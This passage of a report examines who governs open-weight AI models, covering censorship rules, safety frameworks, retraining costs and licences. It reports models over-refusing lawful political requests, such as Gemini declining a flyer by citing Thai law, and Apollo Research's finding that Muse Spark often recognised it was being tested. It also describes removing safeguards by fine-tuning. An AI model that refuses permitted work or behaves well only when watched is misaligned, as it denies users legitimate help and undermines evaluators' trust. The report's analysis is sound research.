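In his August 2026 letter, Zuckerberg seemed to give up some of this authority, writing that an AI agent should share "a person's goals and values, not our company's." Roy Austin, who used to run Meta's civil rights team, objects in *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality* (2026). He argues that some people value bullying or want help to oppress others, and that a model that simply adopts its user's values would serve them too. If Meta trains its models to refuse such people, it is again choosing values for everyone, and if it doesn't, it is choosing to put users' wishes above the interests of the people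 they harm.

### China's content rules

Alibaba and DeepSeek make these choices under legal pressure that Meta doesn't face. China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values", an official Communist Party list of twelve values that includes patriotism, harmony, democracy and the rule of law. The list is too general to guide an engineer, but the same clause is more specific about what services must not generate, including content that incites subversion of state power, harms the country's image or undermines national unity and social stability.

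The measures apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. They do not apply to organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public there, or to a hospital in Kenya that runs Qwen on its own computers. But Alibaba and DeepSeek both run chatbots for the Chinese public, so they need models that comply.

Some of the duties apply to training itself. Companies that use human annotators must give them clear labelling rules that fit the measures. When a provider finds that its service has produced illegal content, it must stop the output, correct the problem by means such as further training, and report it to the authorities. Further training changes the model's weights, unlike an outside filter that blocks forbidden answers before they reach the user.

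In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical standard for testing whether providers meet these duties. A national standard has since replaced it. Under the 2024 version, providers had to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the model's answers to a sample of 1,000 had to be acceptable. They also had to keep two banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. The model had to refuse at least 95% of the questions in the first bank and no more than 5% of those in the second.

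The 5% limit prevents a developer from passing by training its model to avoid politics altogether, because the questions the model has to answer include some about China's political system, history and national heroes. The model needs to answer many political questions in a way an assessor will accept, so the developer has a reason to teach it approved positions as well as refusals.

This process doesn't require Alibaba or DeepSeek to put the same restrictions into the weights they publish abroad. They could train one version for China and another for everyone else, or rely on filters at home. But a second version costs money to train and test, and a company that relies on filters alone is exposed whenever they miss something. A Chinese company might also not want to be known for publishing a model that criticises the Party. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Graham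 Webster notes that China's rules are most developed for services hosted in the country, but that released models still have "some degree of political discipline built into the weights". Someone in Kenya who downloads those weights can therefore get answers affected by Chinese rules that don't apply to them.

### Measuring refusals and slant

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has tested several Chinese models. iHLS's *Study Flags Security Gaps and CCP Alignment in Chinese DeepSeek AI Models* reports that CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek used 190 questions on Chinese history and politics and counted how often the answers repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated about four times as many of these claims as the American models did. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek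 AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that the rate for DeepSeek's V3.1 was 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2–3% for the American models.

CAISI's December 2025 comparison used more questions and a longer list of claims, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. When CAISI asked in Chinese, answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the CCP talking points, roughly the same as a May 2025 version of R1. In English, Kimi's answers agreed with 7%. A user who tests a model only in English could easily miss most of the slant.

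CAISI is part of a government that wants American models to beat Chinese ones, and it chose the talking points. Still, an agency trying to discredit a Chinese company would not invent CAISI's finding that Kimi is relatively uncensored in English. CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered ability and cost but gave no political score, so the figures for R1 and V3.1 may not describe DeepSeek's current flagship.

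Liu and colleagues measured refusals instead. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, some supporting the government and some opposing it. Each request came in three versions that differed only in the names of the cities and the government, so any difference in refusals had to come from the place named. They tested the Chinese models Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6, and the American models GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They also tested two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

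| Share of English requests refused | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Kimi gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city. When researchers named Chinese cities instead, it declined and pointed the user to official channels.

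The Chinese models also refused 59.7% of requests for help with organising people, compared with 32.6% of requests for help with expressing an opinion. They refused organising more often even when the demonstration supported the government. Earlier research found that China's internet censors similarly tolerate a fair amount of criticism but act quickly against anything that might bring people together. In a separate test, three of the four models correctly classified 95% of the purely critical requests as involving no mobilisation, so they were not refusing criticism because they mistook it for organising.

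In a broader but less conclusive comparison, the same researchers asked whether Chinese models, relative to American ones, refuse political requests more often than other harmful requests of similar severity. The estimated difference was 18.4 percentage points, but with so few models it could easily have arisen by chance, and it disappeared when they left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

The 86.1% figure also includes blocks by a company's hosting platform, which Liu and colleagues counted as refusals and could not separate from refusals the model had learned. For the two small models, whose weights are public, the gap between China and a foreign democracy was about 15 points instead of 62. However, one of them is American and both are old and small, so the comparison does not show that platform filters explain the rest of the gap. CAISI's results for DeepSeek are better evidence about the weights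 because CAISI ran downloaded copies itself.

American models have a milder version of the same problem. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models, eight American and two from DeepSeek, through American cloud services with optional filters turned off. Researchers asked for protest flyers and satirical verses about leaders and institutions. The models refused 34% of requests about five countries that punish criticism of the authorities, including China, Thailand and Saudi Arabia, and 14% of requests about five places that don't. DeepSeek's two models can't have caused the whole gap, since they would have had to refuse every request about the restrictive countries and none about the other places.

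Google's Gemini 3 Pro declined to make a flyer against the King of Thailand and cited Thai law, although the request came from Australia. No known law requires an American company to protect the Thai king's reputation in Australia. Other models cited a supposed rule against criticising named leaders, but produced criticism of Donald Trump or King Charles when asked. The Oversight Board couldn't identify the cause, but suggests the restrictions may have come from the models' training data or from general training to be cautious. Meta set up the board, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was among the models tested, so the board is not a wholly disinterested judge of the industry.

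### A question about Taiwan

Suppose a student in Nairobi runs a downloaded copy of R1 and asks whether Taiwan is a country. The web pages and books used to train the model contain many answers. Taiwan has its own elected government, army and currency, China claims it as a province, and most governments don't formally recognise it as a state. After pre-training alone, the model could have given any of these answers.

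DeepSeek then had to prepare the model for a chatbot in China, where an answer that treated Taiwan as independent would count as undermining national unity. It could have used example answers, instructions to raters or both, but it has published neither, so this step is an inference. DeepSeek has disclosed that when it trained R1 to be harmless, it judged the model's written reasoning as well as its final answer. If the criteria for harmlessness included the official position on Taiwan, R1 would have learned to reason towards that position.

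R1's behaviour fits this explanation. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models in Chinese and English on Taiwan's status, and R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Max each scored 0 out of 10 in both languages. In its reasoning, R1 wrote that "Taiwan has been an inseparable part of China's territory since ancient times" and that "we must accurately convey the core position of the One China principle." DeepSeek Chat, an older model that is weaker at reasoning, scored 5 out of 10 in Chinese, and the study attributes R1's lower score to more thorough censorship.

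Any such benchmark depends on a judgement about what a good answer looks like, and a model that declines to call Taiwan a country isn't necessarily repeating propaganda. R1 goes further and presents one government's claim as settled history. The student in Nairobi sees a confident answer and, if the software displays it, reasoning that looks like an independent judgement. Llama 4, if it works as Meta intended, would describe both positions, which would be more informative but would also reflect a policy the student had no part in choosing.

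### What it takes to retrain the answers

The student's university could change R1's answer, because DeepSeek released the model under the MIT licence, a permissive software licence that allows any modification. The easiest method is a system prompt that asks for several points of view, though a prompt doesn't reliably override a model's training. The university could also fine-tune the model, which changes its weights.

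In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer questions on topics that the Chinese government censors, and called the new version R1 1776. Its experts identified about 300 such topics, and its engineers collected some 40,000 prompts on them in several languages. They then produced accurate answers, with sound reasoning, for the model to learn from. Afterwards they tested the model on more than 1,000 sensitive questions, checked that it could still do mathematics and published the new weights.

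The cost of fine-tuning depends mostly on the size of the model. Standard training methods need around 16 bytes of memory for each weight they adjust. R1 has 671 billion weights, so it needs almost 11 terabytes, or at least 134 chips with 80 gigabytes each. At $3 an hour per chip, renting them costs about $400 an hour, or nearly $10,000 a day, not counting failed attempts. A common shortcut freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones, which takes far less memory. This lets someone fine-tune a model of seven or eight billion weights on one good gaming graphics card, often for a few dollars in electricity or rent.

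Running the training takes an engineer who knows the standard tools, and free software handles much of the work for small models. Writing good examples and testing the result are harder. The university would need people who know Taiwanese history and can write in each language its students use, since a correction in English may not carry over to Chinese. It would also need to find the other subjects on which DeepSeek shaped the answers, without a list from DeepSeek. As with the hospital's triage assistant, retraining on one subject could weaken safeguards on another.

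Most organisations will not go to this trouble over a subject that rarely comes up in their work. Those that want different answers can download a retrained model such as Perplexity's R1 1776, but they then rely on Perplexity's judgement about which 300 topics needed correcting and what the right answers were.

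## Who sets the safety tests before release

A developer has to check whether a model can help people make biological weapons before it releases the weights, because nobody can take them back afterward. Other flaws, such as slanted answers about Taiwan, can still be corrected after download by anyone with enough money and skill. In almost every case, the developer also decides which dangers to test for and how much danger is too much.

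Many large developers publish a safety framework that states which dangers they test for and what they do when a model reaches a threshold. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) traces the practice to a May 2024 summit in Seoul and describes the frameworks as if-then commitments, in which a company takes a certain precaution if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with a framework. The list, which predates Meta's latest revisions, includes Meta, OpenAI and Amazon but not Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot. A few governments have started to turn parts of this practice into law, but Bengio and colleagues find that most of it is still voluntary.

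### From a feared outcome to a decision

Hacking is a good example of the process because Meta's April 2026 framework gives some numbers for it. Meta starts by naming catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, such as cyberattacks becoming so much cheaper or easier that they cause "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss." It doesn't specify how many casualties or how much loss would qualify. The framework covers only disasters that are immediate or irreparable, and Meta handles slower harms through other internal procedures.

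Meta places a model at the "high" level if its release could "substantially contribute" to an attack, which Meta defines as being a material factor in the attack.

Testers then set the model simple hacking exercises and allow it ten attempts at each. If it solves fewer than 75% in every category, Meta concludes that the hacking risk is moderate or lower. Allowing ten attempts makes this cut-off more cautious than it sounds. If each attempt independently has about a 13% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − (1 − 0.13)^10, or about 75%. A model that reaches 75% in any category moves on to more realistic tests, such as breaking into a company-sized network from start to finish without setting off an alarm. Meta treats the model as high-risk and does not release it until testers finish those tests.

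Meta can still release a high-risk model if it adds safeguards and shows that they reduce the risk to moderate. In Meta's example for biological weapons, the safeguards might be enough if the model refuses or safely answers at least 80% of a set of dangerous questions, and at least 40% when testers use typical tricks to get round its refusals. A model could therefore meet this example standard while giving unsafe answers to up to 60% of the questions when someone uses those tricks. Meta may require more if a model is unusually capable.

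Finally, executives decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Meta wants them to weigh this risk against the model's benefits, and concedes that it is "impossible to eliminate subjectivity" from that comparison.

Testing is the only step that is mainly measurement. A virologist can measure how many dangerous questions a model answers, but virology can't establish that answering 60% of them is acceptable. Choosing which catastrophes to consider, setting the threshold and approving the release are judgements about how much risk other people should bear. Meta makes these judgements without involving the people who would be hurt in a catastrophe.

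The results of safety tests depend on whom the testers imagine as the attacker. A model that adds nothing to what a state laboratory knows might greatly help an amateur. Zhang finds that developers are often vague about this assumption and proposes that they specify the attacker's skills, knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time before testing begins. Zhang also quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe." That month, Anthropic said that even after extensive testing it could not confidently rule out that its newest public model would help a moderately resourced state build weapons of mass destruction.

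### How Meta's framework changed

The first version of Meta's framework was the Frontier AI Framework (Meta, 2025), which the company replaced in April 2026 with the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. By October, Meta was referring to a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". It's unclear whether this is the April document renamed or a further revision, so the April text is the best available guide to it.

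| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophes covered | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of human control over AI |
| Main hacking scenario | A break-in at a company with the best available defences | A break-in past typical defences that causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss |
| "High" risk | The model gives significant help towards an attack: "Do not release" | The model could be a material factor in an attack: "Deploy with mitigations" |
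| "Critical" risk | The model is essential to an attack and no safeguard is enough: "Stop development" | The same, or merely continuing to develop the model could contribute to an attack: "Develop with mitigations" |
| Open weights | Meta intends to keep releasing models openly | One of several kinds of release, with extra tests |
| Who approves | An unnamed leadership team | The chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk |

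Meta's new labels weaken its policy less than they appear to. Meta dropped the words "stop" and "do not release", and according to its own list of changes, every level now lets work go ahead with sufficient safeguards. Under the 2025 version, staff already had to reduce a high-risk model to moderate risk, after which they could release it, and they could resume work on a critical-risk model once they had found adequate safeguards. The wording still matters, because "do not release" was a default that Meta would have been embarrassed to break, whereas "deploy with mitigations" puts the burden on whoever wants to hold the model back.

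Meta made other parts of its framework stricter. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, an outside commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, said the 2025 version's bar for cyberattacks seemed very high. Meta has since lowered that bar by counting attacks that get past ordinary defences, the kind most hospitals have. The 2025 version also counted a catastrophe only if nobody could already cause it with existing tools. Those tools could include AI models already available, so every release by a competitor might have made Meta's next model look less dangerous. The 2026 version closes this loophole by leaving general-purpose AI out of the comparison.

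Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) promises the same standards for open, API and closed models, but different tests. When Meta is considering open weights, its testers must assume that an attacker can retrain the model, so they train it further in the risk area being tested to estimate how capable it could become. Meta may have a legitimate reason to keep a model closed if it fails this test, since the company can filter and monitor a hosted model well enough to make it safe.

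The framework is weaker on how to make a dangerous model safe to download. Meta's 2025 examples of safeguards, quoted in the commentary, are fine-tuning, misuse filters, blocking certain countries and sanctioned users, and releasing in stages. Filters, country blocks and trained refusals offer little protection once an attacker has the weights, and the 2026 refusal targets of 80% and 40% have the same weakness. Meta says it may raise these targets depending on how it releases a model, but gives no figure for open weights.

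### The report promised for Muse Spark Open

When Meta released Muse Spark Open in October 2026, it said it had given the model additional safety training because the weights would be public. It also said its results showed strong safeguards in every risk category it had measured, and it published detailed results in the model card, the document that accompanies the files on Hugging Face. Meta had promised a full evaluation report, but it is unclear whether it had published the report by early December.

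The April framework calls for a report "in a timely manner" around each major release, and for an update when a model moves from closed to open. Meta reported sooner on its closed models. In April, it released the original Muse Spark with a report of more than 150 pages on its tests, and the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* covered the next version. Meta could still have fixed or withdrawn either model after release. With Muse Spark Open, it uploaded the weights before the full report was ready. A late report could help a hospital decide whether to use the model, but it can't affect Meta's decision to release it.

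Outsiders also contributed more visibly to the tests of the closed model, Muse Spark. The University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model* describes a benchmark of 5,874 scenarios that test whether a model chooses a dangerous tool under pressure, such as when its resources are limited. Muse Spark did so less often than other leading models. But Apollo Research, an independent testing group, found that a nearly finished version of Muse Spark was more likely to recognise that it was in a test than any other model the group had observed. A model that behaves well because it has noticed the test may behave differently outside it. Meta's announcement of Muse Spark Open doesn't name any outside tester.

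Safety may also explain why Meta has kept its best model, Muse Wonder, closed. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Alexandr Wang said Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. But the framework also lets Meta consider other factors in release decisions, so outsiders can't tell whether Muse Wonder failed a test for open release or whether Meta never considered one.

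### OpenAI and the worst version of gpt-oss

OpenAI published more than Meta about how it judged an open release. In July 2025 it postponed gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model in years, to do more safety testing. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers then tried to estimate how much harm a skilled attacker could do with the model. They trained private copies of the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing and to become as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared those copies with other companies' models and OpenAI's own.

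This was a realistic scenario to test. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) counts hundreds of versions of gpt-oss whose safeguards other people have since removed.

Even the altered copies stayed below the level that OpenAI calls "High" in its safety framework. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in making a known weapon than the tools available in 2021. The copies also did worse overall than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the level. The margin was thin, though, and a slightly lower threshold could have put the copies at "High". Zhang reports that on one test of practical lab knowledge, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed model, and that the best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Four months earlier, OpenAI had written that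 its models were on the cusp of "High" in biology.

OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with existing open models. DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 did about as well on the laboratory test. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological abilities of open models but would not advance them substantially.

Özcan and colleagues object that this standard shifts with each release. If every developer asks only whether its model is much more dangerous than the ones already public, small increases in danger can add up to a large one that nobody decided to accept. The objection holds for the comparison with other open models, but not for the "High" threshold, which OpenAI measures against the tools available in 2021, however many models its competitors release.

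They also complain that OpenAI made the decision without external oversight, although according to OpenAI's model card, METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang reviewed the method before release. The reviewers read a draft of the paper and some unpublished details, and had an hour to question the researchers. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the twelve they had marked most urgent. The changes included adding biology training data, replacing an outdated virology test, introducing a test whose questions the model could not have seen before, and explaining more clearly what kind of attacker OpenAI had in mind. OpenAI also published its reasons for rejecting the other three urgent recommendations.

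OpenAI sought advice from competent people who might disagree with it and publicly reported what it did with that advice. This is still consultation on the scale of involvement, because the reviewers improved the estimate of the danger but OpenAI's leadership decided whether that much danger was acceptable. Only a committee of OpenAI's own board had the authority to delay the release.

### What Moonshot left out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

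Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less dangerous by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data before the model's release in October 2026. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%.

Moonshot's filtering doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of its gain over its predecessor. The released model was still far better at hacking than the one it replaced, probably because hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. A model that can find a flaw to repair it can usually find one to exploit it, and Moonshot could hardly remove that ability from a model it sells to programmers.

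Filtering training data suits open-weight models because its effects withstand tampering better than refusals do, although a determined group could still teach the model the missing material.

The filtering affects people in different ways. A hospital's security staff might want to use Kimi to attack their own network and find its weak points before a criminal does, and the filtering makes the model worse at that. A neighboring hospital that has never heard of Kimi is still at risk from whatever ability to attack networks the model retains. Moonshot made a real sacrifice by giving up a higher score in a competitive market, but it will not bear the losses from an attack on either hospital.

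Moonshot does not appear to have consulted hospitals, security researchers or anyone else about this trade-off, or to have stated a threshold. Without a stated threshold, outsiders can't tell whether 81% was its target or simply the score it got after filtering, or whether 90.5% would have stopped the release.

### What DeepSeek and Alibaba have published

DeepSeek gave its fullest account of safety in a *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). It acknowledged that users could trick R1 into producing dangerous content, such as plans for making explosives, and that R1's stronger reasoning made such plans more workable. It also warned that further training could weaken the protections of any public model.

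In a supplement, DeepSeek reported how R1 responded to public and in-house collections of harmful requests, including requests in many languages and attempts to get around its refusals. DeepSeek rated the model's safety as moderate without its filtering system, about the same as a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and considerably better with it. People who download R1 get the model without that system, so its safety is only moderate by this rating unless they add a filter themselves.

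These tests measure how readily R1 helps with harmful requests, whereas OpenAI tried to measure how useful its model would be to an attacker who had already removed the refusals. OpenAI's measurement matters more for open weights. *Nature*'s reviewers got DeepSeek to add detail about the model, including its safety, and few language models have had that kind of scrutiny. But the paper came out in September 2025, eight months after DeepSeek released the weights, so the reviewers had no influence over the release.

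Alibaba has published safety tools rather than thresholds. In 2025 it released Qwen3Guard, a family of open-weight models that flag unsafe requests and answers. A hospital could run one alongside Qwen to catch mistakes, but an attacker would leave it out. Özcan and colleagues note that within weeks of gpt-oss's release, both Alibaba and DeepSeek released open-weight models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations.

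In December 2024, both companies were among seventeen Chinese companies that signed a set of safety commitments from an industry alliance, according to Singer's *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025). The signatories agreed to have testers attack their models to find weaknesses, but they did not agree on a result that would prevent a release. The Chinese content rules also require tests, mostly of whether a model's answers are acceptable.

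Either company may test much more than it publishes. DeepSeek evidently had in-house safety tests before a journal prompted it to describe them. Being Chinese doesn't prevent a company from having a public framework either, since Z.ai helped write one specifically for open weights. But when tests are private, people outside the company can't see which risks it accepted on their behalf, or object that the passing mark was too low.

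### Who could have said no

The outsiders in these cases reviewed methods, built benchmarks or commented after release, and none is known to have had the power to stop an upload.

| Developer and model | Public framework | Stated threshold for release | Outside tester or reviewer | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Muse Spark Open | Yes | Risk no higher than "moderate" after safeguards | None named in the announcement | Two executives; independent directors have a promised but undefined role |
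| OpenAI, gpt-oss | Yes | Below "High" even after hostile retraining, and no substantial advance on existing open models | METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang reviewed the method before release | OpenAI's leadership; a board committee can delay it |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro | None known | None known | None known | Not disclosed |
| DeepSeek, R1 | None known | None known | *Nature*'s reviewers, after release | Not disclosed; Liang controls the company |
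| Alibaba, open Qwen models | None known | None known | None known | Not disclosed |

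## Who writes the licence and the acceptable-use rules

A developer that publishes a model's weights also decides what other people may legally do with them. Meta's lawyers have written special licences for most of its open-weight language models. DeepSeek now uses the MIT licence, a short licence that programmers have used for free software for decades. A hospital that wants to use either company's model normally accepts the terms as they stand or looks for another model.

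Some licences include an acceptable-use policy, which is a list of forbidden uses. The developer writes that too.

### The Llama 4 terms, clause by clause

Meta's terms for Llama 4, published in April 2025, contain most of the restrictions that developers of open weights have tried. Meta reuses its standard clauses from one version to the next, and the grant of rights in its *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) is typical. It lets people use, copy, change and pass on the model anywhere in the world without paying, and they own the changes they make. They accept the terms by clicking a button or by using the files.

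In return, users take on nearly all the legal risk. Meta supplies the model "as is", and users must cover Meta's losses if someone else brings a claim over what they did with it. If the hospital's triage assistant ranked a patient wrongly and he sued Meta, the hospital would have to cover Meta's losses. Users also lose their licence if they sue anyone for infringement over Llama. A newspaper that believed Meta had trained Llama on its articles would have to stop using the model on the day it filed its case.

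Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* requires a company to request separate permission if it and its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly users in March 2025, the calendar month before the release. Meta may refuse "in its sole discretion." The count covers all of a company's products, including hardware, whether or not they use Llama. Later changes in user numbers don't affect whether a company has to ask. Few companies are this big, and several of them compete with Meta. The clause dates from Llama 2, when Nathan Lambert, a researcher at Hugging Face, told Fortune (2023) that Meta probably wanted "a little bit of control" over who used the model and for what.

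Anyone who distributes Llama 4, or a product that contains it, must include a copy of the licence and prominently display "Built with Llama". Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* says that a mention on the last page of a four-page article isn't prominent enough. If a company uses Llama's answers to train and distribute its own model, that model's name must begin with "Llama", even if it contains none of Meta's weights. A competitor could comply easily, but it would advertise Meta whenever it mentioned its own product.

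The licence incorporates Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) by reference, which makes the policy binding. Many of the policy's 22 entries cover conduct that is already illegal in most countries, such as human trafficking and fraud. Others cover lawful work, including military projects and operating power grids or heavy machinery.

Two of the bans could affect the hospital. Users may not deliberately remove safety measures or "enable functionality disabled by Meta". If the hospital retrained Llama 4 to answer a nurse's question about a lethal dose, it would arguably be doing both. Users also may not use the model to operate critical infrastructure, which the FAQ defines as anything governments consider essential to society and the economy. Many governments include hospitals, but the FAQ's own examples are roads, bridges, tunnels and utilities. The FAQ also allows operators of critical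 infrastructure to use Llama for other work, so it's unclear whether the ban covers a triage assistant. The hospital could email Meta to ask, and Meta considers such requests case by case.

Meta publishes its acceptable-use policy as a web page, which gives the location of the latest copy. Meta can therefore edit the list of forbidden uses without changing the licence. A court might have to decide whether an edit binds someone who accepted an earlier version.

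In the policy, Meta excludes people who live in the European Union, and companies based there, from the licence for its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) describes both released versions, Scout and Maverick, as multimodal, so the exclusion covers all of Llama 4. Meta blamed unpredictable European regulation when it first withheld multimodal models from the EU in 2024.

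Whether a company may build on Llama 4 depends on where it is based, rather than where people use the model. A hospital in Lyon is not allowed to download Llama 4 and build a triage assistant, but it can buy one from a Boston company that did. According to the FAQ, the Boston company could have engineers in a Paris office do the work.

If users break any term, Meta may end the agreement, and they must then delete the model. The Llama 3.2 version of this clause does not provide for a warning, time to correct the fault or an appeal. But it does not let Meta end the agreement with users who comply, so on paper they are safer than customers of a hosted model that its provider can retire at any time. To enforce the clause, Meta would also need a way to discover breaches and make users delete their copies.

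### The exception for American defence

On 4 November 2024 Meta announced that it was making Llama available to American government agencies and their contractors for defence and national security. Fortune (2024) reported that Lockheed Martin was using Llama to generate code and analyse data, and that Oracle was adapting it to summarise maintenance documents so that technicians could diagnose aircraft faults faster. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* describes Defense Llama, a version of Llama 3 that Scale AI fine-tuned to help plan military operations and analyse an enemy's weak points.

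Meta's acceptable-use policy banned military use at the time. The Llama 4 policy, published five months later, still bans it, with no stated exception. Meta grants permission through its dealings with particular organisations, and in its FAQ it invites government agencies and their partners to ask about prohibited uses. Someone who read only the published terms would conclude that Lockheed Martin was breaking them.

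Three days before the announcement, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an older Llama model for military work. Meta said this use was unauthorised and broke its policy. Meta decided by itself to help America's armed forces and not China's, and it later extended the offer to several American allies. An American company has understandable reasons for that choice, and many people would have made it too. But someone who had built on Llama partly because of the military ban could not hold Meta to it, since the licence restricts users and leaves Meta free to make exceptions.

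### From Llama's terms to the Muse Model License

With Llama 2 and Llama 3, Meta forbade people to use the models' answers to train other AI models. It lifted this ban with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, but required models trained this way to have "Llama" in their names. Two months later, it introduced the European exclusion with Llama 3.2.

In August 2026 Meta licensed Muse Glimmer, its small model, under Apache 2.0, according to Baseten, a company that hosts AI models. This standard permissive licence lets anyone use, change, sell and pass on the model if they keep the required notices. Baseten adds that a usage policy also applies.

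Two months later, Meta wrote a new licence, the Muse Model License, for the much larger Muse Spark Open. Meta said the licence's "limited commercial terms" let many developers use the model for free. Riley (2026) reported the terms in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*. Developers pay nothing to adapt the model or include it in their own software, but their products must carry the label "Built with Muse Spark Open". Meta again forbids military and critical infrastructure uses. A company needs a separate agreement if it sells the model as a hosted service and has had more than $20 million in gross revenue over twelve months.

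The limit of $20 million a year in revenue affects different companies from the old limit of 700 million users. The old limit applied to the world's largest platforms, which might have put Llama into products that competed with Facebook or WhatsApp. The new one affects companies that sell access to Muse Spark Open and so compete with Meta's own API, a business Meta didn't have when it released Llama 2. A hosting start-up could reach the revenue limit long before it had 700 million users. Meta named seven outside services that offered the model on the day of release, and any of them above the limit would need Meta's agreement to keep selling it.

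Meta has not publicly explained why it licensed the small model under Apache 2.0 but not the large one. A commercial reason seems most likely, because far more customers would pay a hosting company for Muse Spark Open than for a model that runs on a modest computer.

### Looser terms from China

Alibaba also started with a licence of its own. When it published the first Qwen weights in August 2023, it required companies with more than 100 million monthly users to ask for permission, a limit that affected many more companies than Meta's. It then moved to Apache 2.0 one model size at a time. In September 2024, it released most sizes of Qwen2.5 under Apache 2.0, but kept its own terms for the largest model, which has 72 billion parameters, and allowed only non-commercial use of the 3-billion-parameter model. It released all the open sizes of Qwen3 under Apache 2.0 in April 2025.

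DeepSeek changed its terms much faster. In December 2024 it released V3 under its own licence, which allowed commercial use but included a list of forbidden uses. The licence restricts military use, discrimination and certain uses of personal data and automated decisions, among other things (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*). Less than a month later, DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which has no such list. It used the MIT licence again for an update to V3 in March 2025 and for V4 in April 2026.

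A permissive licence on a model doesn't always remove earlier restrictions. DeepSeek also published smaller models made by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers. Chae and colleagues note that these are subject to the terms of the original model as well as the MIT licence. A hospital that downloaded one based on Llama would have to avoid the uses Meta forbids, although DeepSeek added no forbidden uses of its own.

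Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under a modified MIT licence. Anyone could use the model for any purpose, but a commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, had to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently. Meta, by contrast, requires the largest users of Llama to get permission. MiniMax, a developer in Shanghai, used three licences in 2025: its own for MiniMax-Text-01 in January, Apache 2.0 for M1 in June and MIT for M2 in October.

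| Date | Model | Licence | Special terms for large companies | Limits on use in the licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Meta's own | Permission needed above 700 million monthly users | Acceptable-use policy; no use of answers to improve other language models |
| August 2023 | Qwen-7B | Alibaba's own | Permission needed above 100 million monthly users | Some |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Meta's own | As for Llama 2 | Acceptable-use policy; training on answers allowed if the new model's name begins with "Llama" |
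| December 2024 | DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek's own | None | A list that includes military use |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | MIT | None | None |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Meta's own | As for Llama 2 | Acceptable-use policy; no licence for people or companies based in the EU |
| April 2025 | Qwen3 | Apache 2.0 | None | None, though Alibaba has a separate usage policy |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | Modified MIT | Must display the model's name above 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | None |
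| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 | MIT | None | None |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Apache 2.0 | None | None, though a separate usage policy applies |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Muse Model License | Agreement needed to sell hosted access with annual revenue above $20 million | No military or critical infrastructure use |

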